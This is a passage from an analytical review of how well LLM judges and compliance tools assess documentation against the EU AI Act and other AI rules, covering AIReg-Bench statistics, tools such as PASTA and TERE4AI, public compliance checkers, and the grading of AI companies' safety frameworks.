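| Harsh | 0.722 | 0.791 | 0.125 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| No text of the law | 0.654 | 0.752 | 0.583 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

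The harsh prompt cut GPT-4o's bias from 0.458 to 0.125, but it removed only a quarter of the over-grading, and under-grading rose to five times its previous level. The bias is close to zero mainly because these opposite errors cancel out. The rank correlation also fell, from 0.842 to 0.791. Lowering every grade equally would have kept the excerpts in the same order, so GPT-4o became stricter partly on the wrong excerpts.

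A harsher judge could still be worth using if false passes do much more harm than false fails. These averages aren't enough to determine whether it is, because they don't show how many excerpts changed between failing and passing.

The last row is more surprising, because without the law GPT-4o's kappa fell only from 0.775 to 0.654, which is still higher than o3 mini's score with the law. Nearly all of the additional error was leniency, as one might expect from a judge without the list of duties to check against.

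One possible explanation for how GPT-4o could judge compliance without the Act's text in the prompt is that it learned about the Act in training, so the article number was enough for it to recall the gist. If so, removing the text did not remove the model's knowledge of the law.

The other explanation is that the excerpts contain cues that make the law partly unnecessary for grading. The SafeRoute excerpt includes the terms "underrepresentation" and "coverage gaps", and a statement that poor access to data prevented a full remedy. Someone who had never read Article 10 could guess that this system would get a mediocre grade. One expert also remarked that the excerpt's headings follow the legislation closely.

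The method of writing the excerpts makes such cues likely. The prompt for inventing breaches ruled out any that consisted of lies or missing details, so the breach should normally be in the text as a stated fact. That was a reasonable choice for the researchers, because experts can't grade what isn't there. But real documentation often fails because something is missing or vague, and a provider that wants to pass has little reason to confess as fully as SafeRoute's does. (The researchers themselves warn that developers could tailor their documentation to get good grades from an LLM.)

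I suspect both explanations are partly true, but the published tests can't separate them. A new test could do so by giving the model an invented law with unusual requirements that it can't have learned in training, or by rewriting the excerpts so that compliant and non-compliant systems sound equally confident. An even easier check would be to score the excerpts with a program that counts words such as "limitation" and "insufficient". If the program's kappa came close to 0.65, high scores on this benchmark would be much less impressive.

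### Why 0.863 does not beat 0.651

Comparing Gemini's kappa of 0.863 with the experts' alpha of 0.651 doesn't show that Gemini is better at this than a lawyer. The alpha compares individual experts with each other, so it reflects each expert's mistakes and personal strictness. The kappa compares Gemini with the median of three experts, which drops the most extreme opinions.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Quadratically weighted kappa can also be written as:

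weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + squared difference between their averages)

Assume that each expert's grades consist of a judgment that all the experts share plus a personal error, and that the errors are independent and equally large. Set the variance of one expert's grades to 1, with 0.65 from the shared judgment and 0.35 from the error. On average the experts are equally strict, so the last term is zero. Two experts then agree with each other at:

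2 × 0.65 / (1 + 1) = 0.65

The median of three experts keeps only about 45% of the error variance, so its own variance is 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.81. A fourth expert, no better than the other three, would agree with that median at:

2 × 0.65 / (1 + 0.81) = 0.72

Each of the original three would do better still, because a third of their own error variance is shared with the median they helped to produce:

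2 × (0.65 + 0.35 / 3) / (1 + 0.81) = 0.85

The human baseline for the same people on the same excerpts is therefore 0.65, 0.72 or 0.85, depending on the comparison. Gemini's 0.863 is far above 0.65 and about level with 0.85. The fairest baseline for a model whose scores weren't used to calculate the median is 0.72, and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all score well above it. But 0.72 is a rough guide rather than a measured baseline, because the real experts' errors were neither independent nor equal.

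Research on other tasks has found the same effect in real data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that LLMs' alpha was on average 0.08 higher with the majority vote of three human coders than with the individual coders. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined three software engineering benchmarks by comparing each LLM judge with a human rater held out of the panel. The best judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline.

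### Replacing one expert at a time

The alternative annotator test, from Calderon and colleagues, avoids most of this problem because it leaves out one expert at a time and scores both the model and that expert only against the other experts' grades. *AIReg-Bench* applies the test to 60 excerpts, half of the benchmark, with three annotators.

| Model | Experts beaten | At least as close as the expert |
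|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 3 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 3 | 85% |
| Grok 4 | 2 of 3 | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 79% |
| The other six | 0 of 3 | 66% to 76% |

A model passes if it beats at least half of the experts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did. This is better evidence than the kappas that some LLMs can grade these excerpts about as well as a person with legal training. It also makes the other models look worse than their kappas do. GPT-4o didn't beat any of the experts, even though its kappa of 0.775 looks good next to an alpha of 0.651.

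The gap between passing and failing is smaller than it looks in the middle column. Comparing each model with three experts on 60 excerpts gives 180 comparisons. GPT-4o was at least as close as the expert in 143 of them, and Grok 4 in 152. A model counts as beating an expert only if the difference is statistically significant, so a zero means there was too little evidence that the model beat any expert, not that it was worse than all three.

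"Beating" is also a generous word, because the test gives the model an allowance for its lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the comparison is with trusted experts and 0.15 when it is with skilled annotators such as students. With 0.2, the model could win, given enough excerpts, even if it came out at least as close as the expert in only 75% of cases and the expert came out at least as close as the model in 90%. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the allowance exceeded 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. *AIReg-Bench* reports following the published procedure but doesn't give the allowance it used.

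Weak or eccentric annotators also make the test easier. If the three people included the very strict or the very lenient annotator, the model had at least one person who was easy to beat. The test also treats a grade that is too high the same as one that is too low, so a model can pass the test and still judge non-compliant documentation to be compliant.

The newer test from Omar and colleagues could use all 120 excerpts. With a human alpha of 0.651, the model could lower alpha by at most about 0.035 and still pass. Omar and colleagues checked their test on images with known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Nobody could run the same check for the AI Act, because it has no known correct labels.

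A different panel might give a different result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random but seem to have valued different things from the experts. Regulators who enforce the Act might likewise value different things from this panel's six members, who have legal training but are mostly not qualified lawyers.

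### Real documents, a changing law and newer models

The *AIReg-Bench* experts found most of the excerpts plausible, but real assessments involve much more than one excerpt. Compliance professionals interviewed for the paper described a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators, in which an assessor can ask for whatever is missing. The benchmark gives the model one short text about one article of the Act and no chance to ask for more. It doesn't test whether a model can find the relevant passage in hundreds of pages, or notice that the section on data contradicts the section on risk.

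The mix of excerpts probably also raises the scores. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards breaches. Although they asked for subtle breaches, 46% of the expert grades were a 1 or a 5. Documentation from real companies that have all hired consultants may vary much less. In the simplified model above, halving the variance of the shared judgment without changing the errors would lower the experts' agreement from 0.65 to 0.325 / (0.325 + 0.35) = 0.48. The models' scores would also fall.

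*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* includes an extreme case of this, in which at least 95% of the experts' scores on each criterion were 4 or 5. Alpha could therefore be low even though the experts often agreed.

The law has also changed. *AIReg-Bench* describes its grades as a snapshot from September 2025, when there were no court rulings on the Act and the technical standards that will detail its duties were still in preparation. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, it includes new deadlines and new prohibitions. Those changes alone wouldn't alter what Article 10 requires of SafeRoute's training data. The technical standards could matter more, because a system that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. They might also leave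 less room for the differences in interpretation that divided the experts, and some of the 2025 grades might turn out to be wrong.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published scores on this benchmark for 2026 models. Newer studies of LLMs and the Act test other skills. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, had a program sort AI systems by risk level. Virgolin and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and several specialized assistants on questions about the law.

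The closest evidence on newer judges comes from Omar and colleagues, who tested models on 20 datasets, none of them on legal compliance. Gemini 3.1 Pro could replace a human annotator on 16 of the 20 with at least one style of prompt, but GPT-5.6 Terra could do so on only 8 of the 17 it could process. On one dataset, the human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but no model came close to preserving that agreement.

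Current models would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on *AIReg-Bench*, but a higher score would be hard to interpret. The paper first appeared in October 2025 and its dataset is public, so newer models may have seen the excerpts and the experts' grades in training. Room for improvement is also limited because agreement among the six experts is 0.651, and beyond some point a model can raise its score only by reproducing their grading habits.

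## Tools that read AI law and check systems against it

*AIReg-Bench* gives each model a prepared excerpt and the article of the law that applies to it. A company checking its own product has neither, so a person or program has to describe the product, pick out the parts of the law that apply, and break them into requirements that a judge can test. An error at any of these stages can produce a wrong result even if the judge is perfect.

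### Comparing a model card with five laws

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool for small teams without a lawyer. The developer fills in a *model card*, a short structured description of an AI system, with 23 sections on subjects such as intended uses, data collection and human oversight. The tool compares these sections with the articles of the EU AI Act, the GDPR, California's privacy law, Colorado's AI law and a Canadian bill. Claude Sonnet 4 scores each pair of section and article from 0 ("no violation") to 5 ("clear violation") and gives a reason. A check against all five takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

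The model card limits what the tool can find. The template allows 30 to 45 words on human oversight and about 1,000 words in total. The tool also can't check whether the description is true. When 12 developers tried the tool, one said they might remove anything it flagged from their documentation.

Scoring one section at a time can produce odd results too. In a sample of the output, the section that gives the system's name, "Crop Health Monitor", scores a 3 ("possible risk") against one article because the name might imply real-time monitoring.

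Many of the possible pairs are pointless, such as the developer's contact details and an article on risk assessment. An LLM therefore scores in advance how much each section contributes to judging each article, again from 0 to 5, and the tool skips pairs that score 0 or 1. This filter cut 4,907 pairs to 2,204. (The paper calls this a reduction of 44.9%, but 44.9% is the share that remained. It also lists 314 articles, which with 23 sections should give 7,222 pairs.)

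If the filter wrongly removes a pair, no later step can correct the mistake, because the judge never sees that pair. The researchers appear to have built the filter from eight model cards, and a section that contributed nothing for those eight systems could matter for another. They state that the filter loses no coverage, but they don't report a separate check of the pairs it removed.

To test the scores, Yang and colleagues hired three lawyers through a freelancing platform. The lawyers rated 324 pairs, matching each of 18 model card sections with each of 18 articles. Ten articles came from the EU AI Act and eight from California's law, so the test didn't cover the other three laws. The lawyers took 8.7 hours on average, or about a minute and a half to give each pair two scores. The answer key is the median of their scores.

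| | Violation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' agreement with each other (intraclass correlation) | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| PASTA's rank correlation with the key | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| PASTA's average error, in points | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| PASTA within one point of the key | 94% | 87% |

Intraclass correlation measures how closely raters' numerical scores agree, where 1 means perfect agreement. As in the other studies, judging relevance was easier than judging compliance.

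The high figure in the last row rests on a lenient measure, since "within one point" covers much of a scale with only six values. Two people picking scores at random would be within one point of each other in 16 of 36 combinations, or 44% of the time. A program that always answered 1 would be within one point whenever the lawyers chose 0, 1 or 2. Low violation scores were common in this test, so that program might also have reached a high percentage.

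A one-point difference can also matter a lot. A violation score of 3 means a possible risk and 4 means a probable violation, and that difference might determine whether a company calls a lawyer. If the lawyers give a pair a relevance score of 2 and the model gives it a 1, the filter would skip the pair, yet the test counts the two scores as close agreement.

The average error is more informative. An average of 0.284 over 324 pairs adds up to about 92 points. Nineteen pairs were off by two or more, which makes up at least 38 of those points, so at most 54 pairs were off by one. The violation score therefore matched the key exactly in at least 251 pairs, or 77%. But a program that always answered 0 might also do well on this measure. The rank correlation of 0.63 is better evidence that the tool can separate worse pairs from better ones, because a program that gives every pair the same score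 can't rank them.

PASTA tended to score serious violations lower than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues call this pattern conservative, but it is risky in a compliance check because it makes a bad system look better. They also tested only the six sections of each card to which PASTA had given the highest violation scores. This left out the sections with the lowest scores, which could contain violations that PASTA missed.

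Yang and colleagues also added PASTA to the panel as a fourth rater. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.625 for violation and from 0.639 to 0.661 for relevance, which they take as a sign that the tool behaves like a stable additional rater. How much the increase means depends on the kind of intraclass correlation, which they don't specify. One common kind measures the reliability of the raters' average, which usually improves with each competent rater added. If they used that kind, a fourth lawyer as good as the first three would have raised the figures to about 0.66 and 0.70, more than PASTA did.

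### Turning the law into requirements

PASTA gives one score for a whole article, although an article can contain many duties. TERE4AI, the tool that *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* evaluates, divides the law further. It works in several steps:

1. A script splits the AI Act into paragraphs and points, and GPT-6 Astra extracts the individual duties, prohibitions, permissions, exemptions and rights, called *norms*. Article 10(2) alone contains ten.
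2. Claude Opus 5.5, the judge model, accepts each norm, rejects it or holds it for review.
3. GPT-6 Astra proposes facts about a particular system from its documentation, such as its field of use and how autonomous it is. The tool drops any fact whose supporting quotation isn't in the text.
4. After a person has had a chance to correct the facts, a script applies fixed rules to determine the system's risk level.
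5. GPT-6 Astra writes requirements for that system and cites the norms behind each one, and Claude Opus 5.5 checks them.

Checking quotations protects against invented evidence but not missing evidence. In the study, 38 of the 44 facts about a system that the rules can use remained unknown for a hiring tool, and 39 remained unknown for a medical image segmentation tool. A majority of the five experts accepted every fact that the compliance checker proposed, but facts it missed couldn't lower its score.

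Errors also arise when a norm gives the provider a choice or applies only under a stated condition. One expert gave two requirements based on such norms a correctness score of 2 because the word "must" created "an obligation not stated". Another expert gave both a 5. If the first expert is right, a judge that later used these requirements could fail a company for declining something optional.

The tool generated 250 requirements for the two systems. The five experts, all researchers in AI ethics, rated a sample of 37 from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and clarity, and answered yes or no on whether each was specific to the system. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the same 37 with the same guideline. Here it was judging the quality of requirements rather than a company's compliance with them. The table treats 4, 5 and "yes" as good, and counts how often each answer matched the experts' majority.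 (One requirement had no majority on specificity.)

| Criterion | Bad items, by majority | Judge matched majority | Always answering "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Completeness | 0 | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Clarity | 2 | 31 of 37 | 35 of 37 |
| Specific to the system | 0 | 30 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The paper points out that the judge's perfect scores on correctness and completeness are no better than those of a program that doesn't process the requirements. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. The test had no bad items, so the judge's score of 37 out of 37 doesn't show how many it would catch.

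On clarity, the majority of experts found two bad items, both very long requirements about Article 13. The judge passed both and marked down four others that none of the five experts had rated below 4. Two items are very little evidence that the judge is poor at catching bad ones, since a judge that catches three quarters of all bad items would still miss both about one time in 16.

To show with 95% confidence that a judge catches at least 90% of bad items, a test needs at least 29 bad items, and the judge has to flag all 29. Two of the 37 requirements in this sample were bad, and at that rate researchers would need more than 500 requirements to find 29 bad ones. It would be easier to plant errors, for example by deleting an exception or citing the wrong paragraph. *AIReg-Bench* did something similar by having a model write breaches into its excerpts.

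Generous ratings may partly explain why so few items were bad. A sixth expert rated only 17 requirements, so the main results exclude those ratings. This expert rated nine of the 17 below 4 on clarity, while none of the other five rated more than one of them that low.

The majority vote can also hide a judge's skill. On specificity, the judge marked seven of the 37 requirements as not specific to the system, which lowered its score. But six of the 37 had drawn the same objection from at least one expert, and all six are among the judge's seven. Seven requirements picked at random would include all six about once in 330,000 times. The judge and the dissenting experts were clearly responding to the same thing, though it may have been a worked example in the guideline they all received.

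The judge's verdicts also depended on its instructions. The sample came from 14 groups of requirements, and Claude Opus 5.5 had rejected three of them as the tool's built-in checker. With the experts' guideline, it rated all nine sampled requirements from those three groups as good on correctness and completeness. The built-in check gives one verdict for a whole group, so the faults might have been in other requirements in the same groups.

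In an earlier study, *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) compared several tools' assessments of AI Act documentation with legal experts' opinions. They found that one tool, DoXpert, correlated moderately with the experts, and that ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 had important problems. According to the TERE4AI researchers, a system that always answered "yes" did very well in that study too.

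### Picking out the duties that apply

A law contains many provisions that a given system can't meet or breach, such as definitions and duties of regulators. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measured how well LLMs pick out the provisions that do apply. Their project tests AI models' behavior rather than documents, but it starts by turning written standards into a list of requirements, as a document checker would.

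They extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents. The documents include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies' own models should behave, as well as financial rules, reports from the Bank for International Settlements and AI transparency laws. Three models from three companies then voted on whether an AI assistant could comply with or violate each obligation in a single response or action. A majority voted yes for 489 of them.

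Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems to disclose to people that they're dealing with an AI. Rhodes and Singer had predicted that the panel would keep 60% to 90% of the obligations in Article 50, but it kept 39.3%.

To check the panel, one expert judged 30 obligations that it had kept and 30 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which.

| Source of the obligation | Share the panel kept | Kept items that the expert considered binding | Rejected items that the expert considered binding |
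|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' specifications | 68% | 17 of 18 (94%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Rules on financial firms' conduct | 25% | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 2 |
| Analytical guidance | 16% | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 |
| Transparency laws and an acceptable-use policy | 32% (laws only) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 49% | 23 of 30 (77%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |

The drop in precision from 94% to 50% is uncertain because the 50% comes from four items, and Rhodes and Singer give it a confidence interval of 15% to 85%. The broader contrast is better supported. The expert agreed with 17 of the 18 kept items from the companies' specifications and 6 of the 12 from elsewhere, a gap that would arise by chance about once in 100 times. There is no human baseline, and a second expert might have judged the items differently.

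The panel made different mistakes on different documents. For the companies' specifications, nearly everything it kept was binding, but it also rejected many binding obligations. If the rates in the table hold for all 572 obligations from these documents, the panel kept about 367 binding ones and rejected about 102. Even a perfect judge working from the panel's list would therefore miss roughly a fifth of the binding obligations. Much of the text in these documents describes how the assistant behaves instead of giving it an order, and the panel often rejected such descriptions even though a model can violate them.

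For financial rules and guidance, the expert found no wrongly rejected items, but had only eight to check. The main problem there was that the panel took obligations on a firm or a committee to be obligations on an AI system. In a document check, this kind of mistake could lead the judge to fail a company for not doing something the law requires of someone else.

The wording of an extracted obligation can also be wrong. The expert could compare 56 of the 60 obligations with their source text and found 53 of them (95%) faithful. Two of the other three changed the strength of the duty (the difference between "should" and "must"). Some of the faithful ones had also lost a qualifying clause. For example, one covered how the assistant should handle instructions from other AI agents but left out that it doesn't have to follow them.

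Rhodes and Singer argue that lost qualifiers can only make a model look worse than it is, because it gets no credit for correctly using an exception. That is true when the missing words are an exception. Under the code of practice for AI companies, for example, a company that searched properly for an outside evaluator and found nobody qualified would fail if the requirement omitted that exception. But qualifiers can also make a duty stricter. If the same requirement omitted "independent" or "before release", a judge would pass companies that should fail.

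They also had two other models re-judge stored responses. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, but the choice of judge changed one model's compliance score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a company that wants to know whether it complies needs the score rather than the ranking. On the same 40 tests against the strictest rules in OpenAI's specification, GPT-4o failed 22.5%, 35% or 42.5%, depending on the judge.

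### Twelve public checkers

The checkers that companies can find online are mostly much simpler than these research tools. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) collected 45 checkers and studied 12 in detail. Eight of the 12 are questionnaires, two are chat assistants, and two analyze technical material such as documentation or test results. Only the chat assistants use AI, and one of those mostly follows a script. The most popular questionnaire had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

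Tao and colleagues wrote six scenarios, including a recruitment tool that screens CVs, an emotion recognition system for workplaces, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter. They entered each one into all eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The study shows what the checkers cover and how their conclusions are worded, but not how often the checkers are right, because the researchers did not establish a correct legal answer for every report.

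| Part of the AI Act | Checkers that cover it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| Which systems are high-risk (Article 6) | 10 |
| Transparency towards users (Article 50) | 9 |
| Risk management, data governance, documentation, instructions for deployers, human oversight (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14) | 5 each |
| Record keeping; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 12 and 15) | 4 each |
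| Impact on fundamental rights; registration (Articles 27 and 49) | 3 each |

Most checkers can therefore help a company find out whether its system is high-risk, but few examine the duties that follow. Only one of the eight questionnaires covers any of Articles 9 to 15, partly because several of the tools only set out to classify systems. A few multiple-choice questions can also establish that a system screens job applicants, but not whether its training data are good enough. The chat assistants count as covering an article if they can discuss it on request, which is a generous standard.

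None of the 12 tools checks whether the user's answers are complete or consistent, so someone who misunderstands a legal term gets a result based on a wrong description of their system. Sometimes the wording of a question causes the error. In the TÜV Risk Navigator, choosing "real-time biometric identification" immediately classifies the system as prohibited. The ban concerns law enforcement in public places, so a private company with a lawful system would have to answer inaccurately to continue. A checker from the company TRAIL ML includes those conditions in its question.

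The reports also leave much undecided. Tao and colleagues measured the share of sentences that contained at least one hedging expression from a standard list of 213, and it averaged 65% across the 48 reports. Averages for individual checkers ranged from 34% to 92%, although the checker with the highest average produced reports only about three sentences long. In collections of scientific text, the share is between 13% and 23%.

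Some hedging is correct, because many duties in the Act depend on conditions. A word count can't distinguish sentences that state a legal condition from those that avoid a conclusion. But the differences between scenarios suggest that the law's complexity isn't the main cause of the hedging. Reports on the spam filter, which official guidance treats as minimal risk, averaged 73%, while those on the CV screening tool, which has many more duties, averaged 49%. One report on a general-purpose model says that high-risk obligations "may apply directly or indirectly", but doesn't tell the user how to find out whether they do.

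Firm language doesn't necessarily help the user either. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", only 52 gave an instruction someone could carry out. Most of the others named a duty without explaining how to fulfill it. Four of the eight questionnaires also don't identify whether the user is the provider of the system or the organization that deploys it, although the Act gives each different duties.

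The chat assistants ask less rigid questions, but their answers are less stable. Tao and colleagues gave the same prompt to EU AI Act Insight GPT running on two underlying models. With GPT-4o, it wrongly classified the system as prohibited, and with GPT-5, it correctly classified the system as high-risk. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a checker might also abandon a correct answer if a user objected to it.

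Virgolin and colleagues built such an objection into their test of AI Act assistants. In the harder mode, a follow-up message warns that the first answer may contain hallucinations, and only the second answer counts. The test has 110 questions, each with a checklist of points a correct answer must include. Only two of five assistants built to answer AI Act questions consistently did better than general-purpose systems with web search or a simple document search.

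## Grading the safety frameworks of AI companies

Most of the AI Act duties discussed so far apply to particular products, such as hiring tools. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and their safety frameworks address many of these. At least 12 companies had published or announced a safety framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

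Frameworks consist largely of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model, and at the "Critical" threshold it must also have them during development.

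METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists nine elements that frameworks tend to share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The elements include thresholds, safeguards, protection of the model from theft, conditions for halting development, and some form of oversight.

### The rules that frameworks answer to

The first frameworks, from 2023, were voluntary. Two sets of rules now refer to them.

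One is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which contains the safety chapter quoted at the start. Companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, but a company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's requirements. Under Measure 4.1, the company must define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be "measurable" and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

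California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

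A judge could reach different verdicts on the same text under SB 53 and the EU code. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks is that a model gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift" beyond what public tools offer. Amazon says controlled trials can measure uplift, but it doesn't say how much is material. This probably satisfies SB 53, which requires a description of the company's approach. Under the EU code, a judge has to decide whether a threshold is "measurable" when the company names the quantity but not the cut-off, and two careful lawyers could easily disagree about that.

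### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Outside groups have also written their own criteria, and the most detailed set comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI. In an assessment from December 2025, since revised, they graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They describe them as an aspirational benchmark, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is breaking the law.

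The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions:

- risk identification, including whether the company looks for risks nobody has listed yet
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk the company accepts and where it sets its thresholds
- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards and the checks on whether they work
- risk governance, or who makes the decisions and who can challenge them

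Each criterion has a short checklist, and the possible scores are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it addresses it partially with "limited information", and 50% if it addresses it moderately with "decent information". Firm commitments score higher than wording such as "we may consider".

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so much of the gap is not for lack of examples. All 12 companies got 0% on the criterion that asks them to state the risk they accept entirely in numbers, as a severity multiplied by a probability. On the search for unknown risks before deployment, no company got more than 10%. (SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company from the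 United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.)

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework describes a process, and in how much detail, but not whether the process is any good. A company could therefore score well with precisely defined thresholds that are far too high.

### One criterion from text to score

Criterion 4.3.2 is that "the company involves external auditors". According to its checklist, the framework should refer to outside reviews of the company's risks, controls and adherence to the framework, ideally by reviewers who are fully independent and have enough access.

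Anthropic's framework contains this commitment: "On approximately an annual basis, we will commission a third-party review". The review covers whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. Stelling and colleagues gave the commitment 75%. They deducted points because the review concerns procedure rather than results and Anthropic doesn't specify what access the reviewers will have.

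Amazon got 50%. The main passage that Stelling and colleagues quote is "We work with specialized firms and academics to red-team our models", which means outsiders attack the models to find weaknesses. They caution that Amazon doesn't specify whether these outsiders have an auditor's independence. The score seems generous, because testing a model is different from checking whether a company follows its own policy. A stricter grader using the same checklist could have chosen 25% or even 10%.

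Google DeepMind scored 10%. The graded version of its framework has a clause about engaging external actors "where appropriate" that is nearly the same as the one discussed at the start. The graders also quote that clause under another criterion, whether outsiders validate the company's analysis of how harm could occur, and give the company 0% on it.

The weights determine how much such a disagreement matters. External auditors count for half of the audit score, audit for a fifth of governance, and governance for a quarter of the total:

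0.50 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 2.5% of the overall score

Reducing Amazon's grade on this criterion from 50% to 25% would therefore lower its overall score by only about 0.6 points. Other criteria carry more weight. For example, coverage of the main risks known from the literature counts for 5% of the total, so a single step between 25% and 50% changes the overall score by 1.25 points, about as much as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

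### Who graded, and how far they agreed

One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team repeated this until disagreements were "minimal". They publish no agreement figure, and the procedure couldn't have produced a proper one, because only one person scored each criterion from scratch and the reviewers started from that person's score.

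This leaves no human baseline, but the team published a quotation and a reason for each score, so anyone can check the work. For example, Anthropic got 50% and Amazon 25% on the criterion for known risks, although both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since the checklist allows further credit for explaining how the company chose its risks, and Anthropic does explain this. But the reason given for Amazon's score wrongly lists nuclear and radiological risks as missing, just after crediting Amazon with covering "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks. Scoring one step higher on this criterion would move Amazon above Microsoft in the ranking.

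An LLM judge that scored Amazon at 50% here would lose points for disagreeing with the answer key, and it might well be right.

### Letter grades and lists of what is present

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel instead of a detailed checklist to grade companies. Seven AI researchers and governance experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, collected up to June 3, 2026, and gave each company a grade from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, so two experts could agree on every fact and still choose different grades. The published grade is the average of the experts' grades. Individual grades are confidential, and there is no figure for how closely the experts agreed.

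METR records which of its nine elements each framework contains and quotes the relevant passages, but it doesn't assign grades. The table shows the three results for each of the 12 companies in the SaferAI assessment. A dash means the panel did not grade the company.

| Company | Elements present, of 9 (METR) | Score on 65 criteria (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) |
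|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | – |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | – |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | – |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | – |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | – |

METR found 89 of a possible 108 elements (82%) across the 12 frameworks, while the median score on the SaferAI criteria was 18%. The six frameworks with all nine elements scored between 18% and 34% on the SaferAI criteria. Privacy policies also had this gap between mentioning something and doing it adequately, but it is much wider here.

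The two assessments sometimes seem to contradict each other about the same text. METR counts the timing and frequency of evaluations as present in the frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Stelling and colleagues gave all three 0% for evaluation frequency, the score for a subject that a framework doesn't mention. Different definitions explain most of this. For METR, it can be enough for a framework to say that the company tests models before deployment, whereas the SaferAI criterion concerns repeating tests at regular intervals and as models grow. An LLM judge given only the words "evaluation frequency" could defend either answer.

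The panel's grades put the five companies in both assessments in almost the same order as SaferAI's scores, with only Meta and Google DeepMind swapped. This is mildly reassuring, but the assessments aren't independent, since the panel's four framework indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. The assessments also cover different versions of some documents, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

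The panel also considered information outside the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, yet each got a D− in this area. The Future of Life Institute attributes those grades largely to Chinese regulation. xAI, which has a framework, got a D, one step higher. DeepSeek, which hasn't published one, got an F. No judge could reproduce these grades from the frameworks alone.

### The missing test of LLM judges

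There seems to be no published study comparing an LLM judge's grades for these frameworks with human experts'. Some related work suggests what such a study might find.

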